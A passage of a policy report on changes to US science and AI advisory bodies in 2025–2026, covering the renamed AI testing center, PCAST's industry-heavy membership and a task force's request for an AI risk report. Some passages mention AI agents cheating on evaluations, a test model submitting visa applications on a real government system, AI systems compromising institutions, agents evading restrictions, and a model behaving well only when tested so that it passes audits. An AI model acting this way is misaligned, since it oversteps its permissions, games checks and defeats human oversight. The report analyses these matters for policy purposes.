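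Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, defended the merger in the department's announcement, saying that one committee could handle questions that cross disciplines "in a streamlined and flexible way". The argument is reasonable in the case of AI, which researchers now use in all six fields. Separate committees on nuclear physics and computing might each have reviewed half of the same project.

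Gil picked the 21 members, and the department named them on 3 February 2026. The chair is Persis Drell, a Stanford physicist and former provost who directed a national laboratory. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026) singles out three members for their work on AI: Bill Dally of NVIDIA, who served on the generative AI group of Biden's science council; Michael Mahoney of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory; and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. The others come from universities, laboratories, foundations and companies.

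The committee is to advise on the Genesis Mission, fusion and quantum research. Its published task does not mention catastrophic risk, but the committee could examine the automated laboratories that the Genesis Mission is meant to explore. These laboratories raise some of the same questions about supervision that Biden's council discussed in 2024.

This replacement was the most orderly of the changes. The department transferred the old committees' unfinished assignments to the new one, which should preserve some of their knowledge. But the new committee did not meet until 27 March 2026, more than seven months after the old ones ended, and Trump launched the Genesis Mission during the gap. The committee's 21 members cover fields from particle physics to biology, so it has few specialists in any one field and may need subcommittees for detailed work.

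### The National Science Board

The National Science Board has more power than an advisory committee. Congress created it in 1950 to set policy for the National Science Foundation (NSF) and to advise the president and Congress on science. NSF runs the pilot of the National AI Research Resource.

On 24 April 2026 the White House personnel office told Keivan Stassun, an astronomer at Vanderbilt University, that he had lost his seat on the National Science Board. He said he received no explanation. Other members received the same news, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said multiple sources had told her staff that Trump had fired the entire board. The White House did not reply to a request for comment, according to NTD's *National Science Board Members Removed, Says Top Democrat* (2026).

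The board's 24 members serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up every two years. A president would therefore normally fill 16 seats over a four-year term, and some members would always remain from the previous administration. Trump removed that overlap by firing every member. Some had only two weeks left to serve, so waiting for their terms to end would have delayed their replacement only slightly. The board was due to meet on 5 May.

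NSF had also been without a permanent director since the previous one resigned in 2025. Trump had nominated Jim O'Neill for the post and asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by about 55% for 2027, though Congress had largely rejected a similar cut the year before. Lofgren feared that Trump would fill the board with loyalists who would not object to such plans. Stassun thought that removing the board was a major step backward at a time when science and technology would decide the country's future. Neither mentioned AI specifically, but the board could have been a well-informed critic of decisions about the research resource.

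### The Academies' contracts

The administration had financial leverage over the National Academies through government contracts, which usually allow an agency to end work for its own convenience. In 2025 agencies canceled dozens of the Academies' contracts, and the Academies laid off staff.

Losing employees matters more to the Academies than it would to a typical advisory committee, because consensus studies depend on professional staff who know how to run a study on a contested subject.

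Private donors can replace some of the money, as they did for the publications on safety-critical systems and cybersecurity, and they may be more willing than agencies to pay for work on catastrophic risk. But donor-funded studies lack the readers in government that commissioned studies have, since an agency that commissions a study has at least decided that it wants an answer, and the staff who asked for it may be waiting to use it.

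### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The government's AI testing center has had three names in three years. It produces the kind of evidence that outside advisers need and can rarely collect themselves, but it is not an advisory body because its staff are officials.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The department presented the change as a way to evaluate AI systems and find threats in both American and foreign ones, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

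Opinions differed on how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Carvao also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised national security standards that would not limit companies.

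The center's later work supports MacKenzie on misuse. Its current description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are among the dangers that most concerned Biden's officials. The list omits loss of control, although the center has published relevant research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations. The center also has a newer duty, largely unrelated to testing, to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

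*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that an order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. CAISI then received its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term makes official documents harder to read, because superintelligence ordinarily means AI far more capable than people, while a "superintelligence standard" could now apply to a system as simple as a spam filter.

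In May 2026, NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a focus on measurement, adoption and innovation, according to *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (Edwards, 2026). The consortium, founded in 2023, had brought together more than 280 companies, universities and other groups to develop guidelines for measuring AI. Existing members could stay if they accepted the new structure.

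The consortium's name no longer includes "safety", but one of its six task groups deals with chemical and biological security. Another studies misinformation and flawed reasoning in language models to help intelligence analysts, even though Trump's AI Action Plan had directed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework. None of the six groups focuses specifically on loss of control.

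### Who CAISSI's staff answer to

Changes in leadership and publication have probably affected the center more than changes to its name. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

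In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking about this in August. The halt was not complete, because the center's website features an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The restriction may cover only American models, but the government has not explained it publicly.

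Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger role in supervising the center. In April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, OSTP director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan in October for three senior members of the center to move to the White House and report to the two men. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

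On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The center's budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

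The center has always belonged to a department whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so it was never legally independent, and the White House could already have suppressed a report through Lutnick. Its practical independence came from its specialist staff, its parent agency's reputation for neutral measurement, and its habit of publishing results. If the center published its tests of American models, outside experts could check the findings for distortion themselves instead of having to trust whoever supervises the staff.

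Kratsios co-leads Trump's science council, which has been asked to report on AI risk, so he would oversee both the government's testers and the outside advisers most likely to need their results. That could give the council's members better access to the evidence, but it would also give him considerable control over what they see.

### Earlier turnovers

New presidents have often cut committees and replaced advisers. In February 1993 Bill Clinton told agencies to eliminate at least a third of the advisory committees that no statute required. In June 2019 Trump ordered a similar cut to committees that agencies had created themselves, and Biden revoked that order on his first day in office. Executive Order 14217 was therefore fairly ordinary, and it set no numerical target.

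Mass dismissals also had precedents. Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, removed hundreds of members from Pentagon advisory boards in early 2021 while he reviewed which boards to keep. Homeland Security secretary Alejandro Mayorkas fired the members of his department's general advisory council and then appointed new ones, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary renews Homeland Security Advisory Council*. Noem renewed the same council in March 2025 with 35 seats instead of 40. Dismissing every adviser in the department on the first day was still unusually abrupt.

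In his first term, Trump left PCAST empty from January 2017 until October 2019, without needing to fire anyone or close anything. For about two of those years, he also had no Senate-confirmed director of OSTP. For his second term, he chose the venture capitalist David Sacks to lead the council in December 2024, before taking office, a difference that McKenzie noted at the time. By this measure, his second administration began with more interest in having a science council than his first.

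The removal of all the National Science Board's members at once appears to be unprecedented. Congress staggered their terms so that the board's membership would change gradually. The cancellation of so many Academies contracts in one year also seems to be new, since earlier administrations that disliked an Academies report generally ignored it and kept commissioning others.

The changes at the testing center, which is only three years old, have no close precedent. During PCAST's long vacancy, federal scientists kept publishing their own research, so outsiders could still learn much of what the government knew. Outsiders now learn about the most capable American AI models mainly from the companies that build them and from testers abroad, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

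## The science council of 2026 and the AI risk report asked of it

Trump established his PCAST through Executive Order 14177, according to the council's White House web page. He signed the order on 23 January 2025 but did not appoint members until 25 March 2026. In October 2026 a White House task force asked the council for a report on AI risk. That request comes closer to the subject of catastrophic risk than anything Biden asked of his science council. Twelve of the 13 people Trump appointed in March came from business, and several of their companies build or supply the systems that the council would have to assess in the report.

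### Fourteen months without members

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) describes the council as a way to speed up American technology. Its goals include "bold investments in innovation" and fewer bureaucratic barriers. The fact sheet mentions safety once, in praise of Trump's first-term policies on self-driving cars, drones and biotechnology, and does not mention dangers from AI.

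For 14 months PCAST had no members other than its co-chairs, Michael Kratsios of OSTP and the venture capitalist David Sacks. During that time the administration published its AI Action Plan and launched the Genesis Mission, so PCAST's outside members had no part in either. The council is due to expire on 30 September 2027 unless Trump extends it again, which gives the members he appointed in March 2026 about 18 months to work.

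### Twelve business figures and a physicist

These were the appointments of 25 March 2026, as listed by Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*:

| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| AI models and online services (2) | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta); Sergey Brin (co-founder of Google) |
| Chips, computers and cloud services (5) | Jensen Huang (NVIDIA); Lisa Su (AMD); Michael Dell (Dell Technologies); Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) |
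| Nuclear energy (2) | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo); Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| Investment and other start-ups (3) | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz); David Friedberg (formerly of an agricultural technology company); Fred Ehrsam (co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase) |
| Universities (1) | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) |

A few of them had advised the government before. Catz was an NSCAI commissioner, Su belonged to Biden's council and its working group on generative AI, and Dell served on PCAST under George W. Bush.

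Companies have always had seats on PCAST, but Taylor writes that earlier councils drew mostly on chief technology officers and heads of research. Only two of the seven industry members in Trump's first term were chief executives. NVIDIA's chief scientist sat on Biden's council, and its chief executive, Huang, sits on the current one. A chief executive has the power to order a technical evaluation, though a chief scientist is more likely to follow it in detail. Some of the new members could do both, since Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard all have doctorates from MIT.

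*Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) describes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and representatives of Microsoft as "notably absent" from the council. Nobody from Anthropic was named to it either.

The administration said little about risk when it announced the members. In a press release that Goldman quotes, OSTP said the council would examine what new technologies mean for American workers. Sacks wrote that the council would recommend policies to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI and other fields.

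In May Trump added Pam Bondi, whom he had fired as attorney general in early April. She was to focus on national infrastructure and coordinate between officials and the executives on the council, according to the Miami Herald's *Bondi named to Trump's AI committee; diagnosed with cancer* (2026). Sacks, by then a former White House adviser but still co-chair, said nobody was better placed "to support PCAST" and advise the president on legal and regulatory matters. His wording leaves unclear whether Bondi has an ordinary seat or a staff role. The White House promised further appointments "in the near future" when it announced the first 13 members, but it does not appear to have made any since Bondi's.

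### The academic share

Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* gives comparable figures for the last three councils, leaving out the chairs:

| Council | Academic members | All members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 7 | 13 | 54% |
| Biden | 19 | 28 | 68% |
| Trump, March 2026 | 1 | 13 | 8% |
| Trump, since May 2026, counting Bondi | 1 | 14 | 7% |

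The first-term figure depends slightly on method. Taylor counts everyone who served at any point in that term and gets 8 university scientists out of 15, or 53%. The 2026 figure barely depends on method, because Martinis is the only member who might count as a university scientist. He shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on quantum effects in electrical circuits. According to Scientific American, every council since 2001 except Trump's two has had at least ten academic members.

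Later appointments could raise the share of academics, but not to its first-term level. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, pointed out that Trump could still name 11 people under the order's limit of 24. If all 11 were academics, the council would have 12 academics out of 24 members. If Bondi takes one of those seats, the maximum would be 11 out of 24, or 46%.

Evans was not surprised by the membership. He said that presidents have historically filled PCAST to match their own priorities, and that this group's expertise was "narrowly focused on AI, quantum and nuclear fusion". AI and quantum science are the administration's top research priorities.

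The count also matters less in drafting a report than one might expect, because subcommittees do most of PCAST's work and staff of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center in Washington, write much of the text. The staff can read the research and call in outside experts, as Biden's working group did. But the members decide which experts to believe and must approve the final wording.

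### Should AI companies advise on AI?

The best argument for appointing executives is that their companies know things about AI that nobody else does. Developers see how a model behaves before release, which safeguards fail and what their staff worry about. University researchers mostly study models after release, and the reported halt to the government's capability reports in June left them with less information. Kratsios made a general case for the appointees, saying PCAST "unites America's brightest minds". Laura Greene, the physicist who co-led Biden's working group on generative AI, praised Martinis and Su as outstanding in both science and technology.

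But the council knows less about frontier models than its members' fame suggests. Of the main developers of these models, only Google and Meta have someone on the council, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang, Su, Dell and the two Oracle members know a great deal about the chips and data centers that AI runs on. This knowledge helps in forecasting how quickly AI might improve, but much less in judging whether a model could hide its goals.

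The other advantage is access. Deborah Stine, who staffed the council under Obama, said that a membership in line with the president's priorities can have "direct access and influence at the highest levels of decision-making" (quoted in Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*). But these executives hardly need a council to be heard. Zuckerberg, Huang and Su attended a White House lunch for technology leaders on 29 September, along with Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who are not members.

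Critics object mainly to the members' financial interests. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that nearly every member had "a direct financial stake" in the policies PCAST was supposed to advise on. Rock-Torcivia adds that Google, Meta and NVIDIA each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and that Google is a defendant in several federal antitrust cases.

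Financial stakes can push members toward different policies. A company that sells AI chips loses money if rules slow the industry, but a large developer might welcome expensive safety rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Most members still have something to lose if AI policy goes against their position.

NSCAI and Biden's council had conflicts of this kind too, but more of their members had no such interest and could object. Greene, an academic, questioned Google DeepMind's new materials in front of Biden's council. The published report left out her doubt, so having academics on a council does not guarantee a candid report. But such an objection is less likely to come up on the 2026 council, which has one academic among its 13 members.

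Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, made the narrower complaint that the council had "not a single biologist", which he thought left the country badly prepared for an age of biotechnology. His complaint became more important in October.

Nobody appears to have challenged the council's membership in court under FACA's balance rule, as happened with the government's main vaccine committee.

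### From "negative forces" to a task force

On 13 September 2026, Trump played down the need for checks on AI development and said he did not want to give up the American lead over China. He accepted there should be some regulation but did not say what kind. He blamed unidentified "negative forces" for warnings that the technology was moving too fast with too little oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

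His tone then changed more than once. Later that month he said the government would watch the industry closely through the Department of Justice. On 29 September, the day he made "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI, he announced an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. The companies promised stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier development. The accord also encourages them to meet regularly and agree on safety standards among themselves. It is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

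The administration also had nonpolitical reasons to act. OpenAI's systems had recently compromised the technology company Hugging Face and institutions in several countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* cites these incidents as a reason for formal notification procedures.

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The other three leaders are Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office and a former partner at Andreessen's investment firm; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Clayton told The Wall Street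 Journal that the group would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

Kupor explained the preference for voluntary measures in an interview with Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. He thought the worst mistake would be to write rules as if knowledge about AI were fixed, because such rules would have unintended consequences. He and other officials expect securities law to give the companies' promises some force. A company that hires an outside auditor and sends the findings to its board creates a record, and directors who hide a serious finding from investors risk lawsuits and penalties.

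That might deter a company from misleading its shareholders. It would do much less about a danger that a company disclosed honestly and then failed to fix. It also relies on punishment after the fact, which is little use against a catastrophe.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers and that Clayton oversaw in his old job. That body has an independent board that includes directors chosen to represent the public. It also has thousands of members, while an AI version would start with six. Nguyen thinks such a body could work, but he thinks nobody would trust the companies if they alone decided what safety means, how to measure it and who judges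 it. He wants a national laboratory or a federally funded research center to help choose what to measure, and a technology policy group to speak for the public.

### The meeting of 15 October

The task force took what it called its first action before it had formally met. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The four leaders responded by warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

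At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report from PCAST. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, gives the three areas of risk that the council is to evaluate:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection
- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- model control and accountability

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). According to a White House account of the meeting, the officials did not discuss new laws or rules.

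The charter would be the best guide to what the task force wants from PCAST, but the White House does not appear to have published it and probably has no duty to. FACA does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the task force can keep its meetings and papers private, unlike PCAST, which has outside members.

### How the request compares with the three routes to catastrophe

| Route to catastrophe | Area in the request | Match |
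|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybersecurity and infrastructure; biosecurity and dual use | Close |
| Escalation of war | None by name | "Dual use" might include military systems |
| Loss of control | Model control and accountability | Depends on what "control" means |

Two of the three areas cover the best-known forms of misuse. "Dual use" normally refers to technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, so the council could also look at chemical weapons under that heading. For both areas, the council could build on work the National Academies published on AI and biology in 2025 and on AI and cyberattacks in June 2026.

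Escalation of war is missing, as it was from Biden's order. The omission is a little odd for a task force led by the head of the intelligence agencies and a senior Pentagon official. They may regard military AI as a matter for their own agencies. Catz, who was on NSCAI when it analyzed how automated weapons could start a war, would be the obvious member to raise the subject.

Three years before Trump's task force, Biden's officials had named nearly the same dangers in Executive Order 14110: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control. The two administrations disagreed much more about what companies should have to do than about which dangers deserved attention.

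In his article, Nguyen expects companies left to themselves to measure how dangerous their models' cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, how controllable and aligned the models are, and whether AI can develop itself automatically. PCAST's list covers the first two but does not name automated AI development. That ability could matter for all three areas, because it might make models more capable faster than anyone could update the safeguards. The council could include it under "model control", but the wording does not require that.

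### What "model control" might mean

The phrase could mean preventing loss of control, which is roughly how Trump's AI Action Plan uses the word "control". The visa application incident also suggests this reading, since a model took actions on a real government system during a test.

"Control" also has an older meaning in corporate law and accounting, where internal controls are the procedures a company uses to check its own work, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment. The accord asks companies for controls of this kind, and Clayton spent years enforcing similar requirements on public companies. The word "accountability" also fits this meaning better than the first.

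The two meanings lead to very different questions about the visa case. Someone studying loss of control would ask why the model submitted the applications, whether its operators noticed in time, and whether anything would have stopped it if it had been doing something dangerous. An auditor would ask when Anthropic told the government, which manager was responsible, and what the company changed afterward. The task force's public warning addressed only the auditor's questions.

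The request most likely covers both, with more weight on procedures. A council that wanted to study loss of control could do so under this heading, and the subject is hard to avoid now that companies regularly disclose cases of agents evading restrictions. But its members could also write a respectable chapter on audits, incident reports and board committees without asking whether those measures would work against a system that was trying to get around them. Auditors look for failures that people have thought of, and a capable model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it could pass every audit.

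None of the council's members is known mainly for research on controlling AI systems, so whether the report deals with that subject properly will probably depend on whether the staff bring in experts who do that research.

### What answer does the administration want?

The request is fairly easy to reconcile with Trump's September remarks. He had said that some regulation was necessary, and commissioning a study does not commit him to anything. The request also came from the task force, and there is no sign that Trump chose the three areas himself. Officials who would rather avoid legislation can use a pending report as a reason to wait.

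Officials asked PCAST about cyberattacks, biosecurity and control rather than jobs or competition with China, which were much closer to what Kratsios and Sacks had said the council was for. That choice suggests at least some officials wanted a serious answer.

The administration is divided over AI oversight. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael worry that new regulation could slow development or reduce competition. Michael helps lead the group that asked for the report, and Sacks co-chairs the council that will produce it. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win.

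The members also know what Trump thinks of people who warn about AI. If they reported serious danger, they would be on the same side as his "negative forces", and he can dismiss any of them at any time. They may be better protected than most advisers, since few depend on a federal grant or a government job for their careers. But their companies' contracts, court cases and export licenses do depend on the government, and these are worth far more than an unpaid council seat.

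### Twelve February

The task force has 120 days to advise the president, and Gold reports that this period began when the charter was adopted. Counting from 15 October 2026, it ends on 12 February 2027. PCAST's own deadline does not appear to be public, but the officials would need its report some time before then to use it.

That is a short deadline. Biden gave his council 180 days for its report on AI in research, and the council's working group had already existed for five months when he signed the order. The Academies' biology study took more than 16 months from order to publication and covered only part of one of PCAST's three areas. A short deadline does make the evidence in a report finished by February less likely to be out of date when the report appears.

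The companies may settle some of the questions first. On 3 December the task force's leaders and the six signatories set deadlines for four goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

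If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have written their control standards before the 120 days are up, and possibly before PCAST reports on model control. Google, Meta and NVIDIA signed the accord, and each has a founder or chief executive on the council. Those members could therefore end up evaluating standards that their own companies had just helped to write. PCAST could avoid this by reporting early, so that the companies could base their standards on its report.

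As of early December 2026, PCAST does not appear to have published a draft, named a working group or academic consultants for the report, or held a public meeting about it. Rock-Torcivia wrote in March that the council's first recommendations were due within 90 days, which would have been by late June, but none seem to be public.

Work on the report could be under way despite the public silence, since a subcommittee can draft a report in private before the full council discusses it in public. Officials might close that discussion too if it involves classified material, which is a real possibility because the director of national intelligence requested the report and it covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. They could also publish one version and keep a fuller one secret.

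If the report is public, FACA would require a response to Congress within one year. For a report published on 12 February 2027, that deadline would fall in February 2028, more than four months after the council is due to expire.
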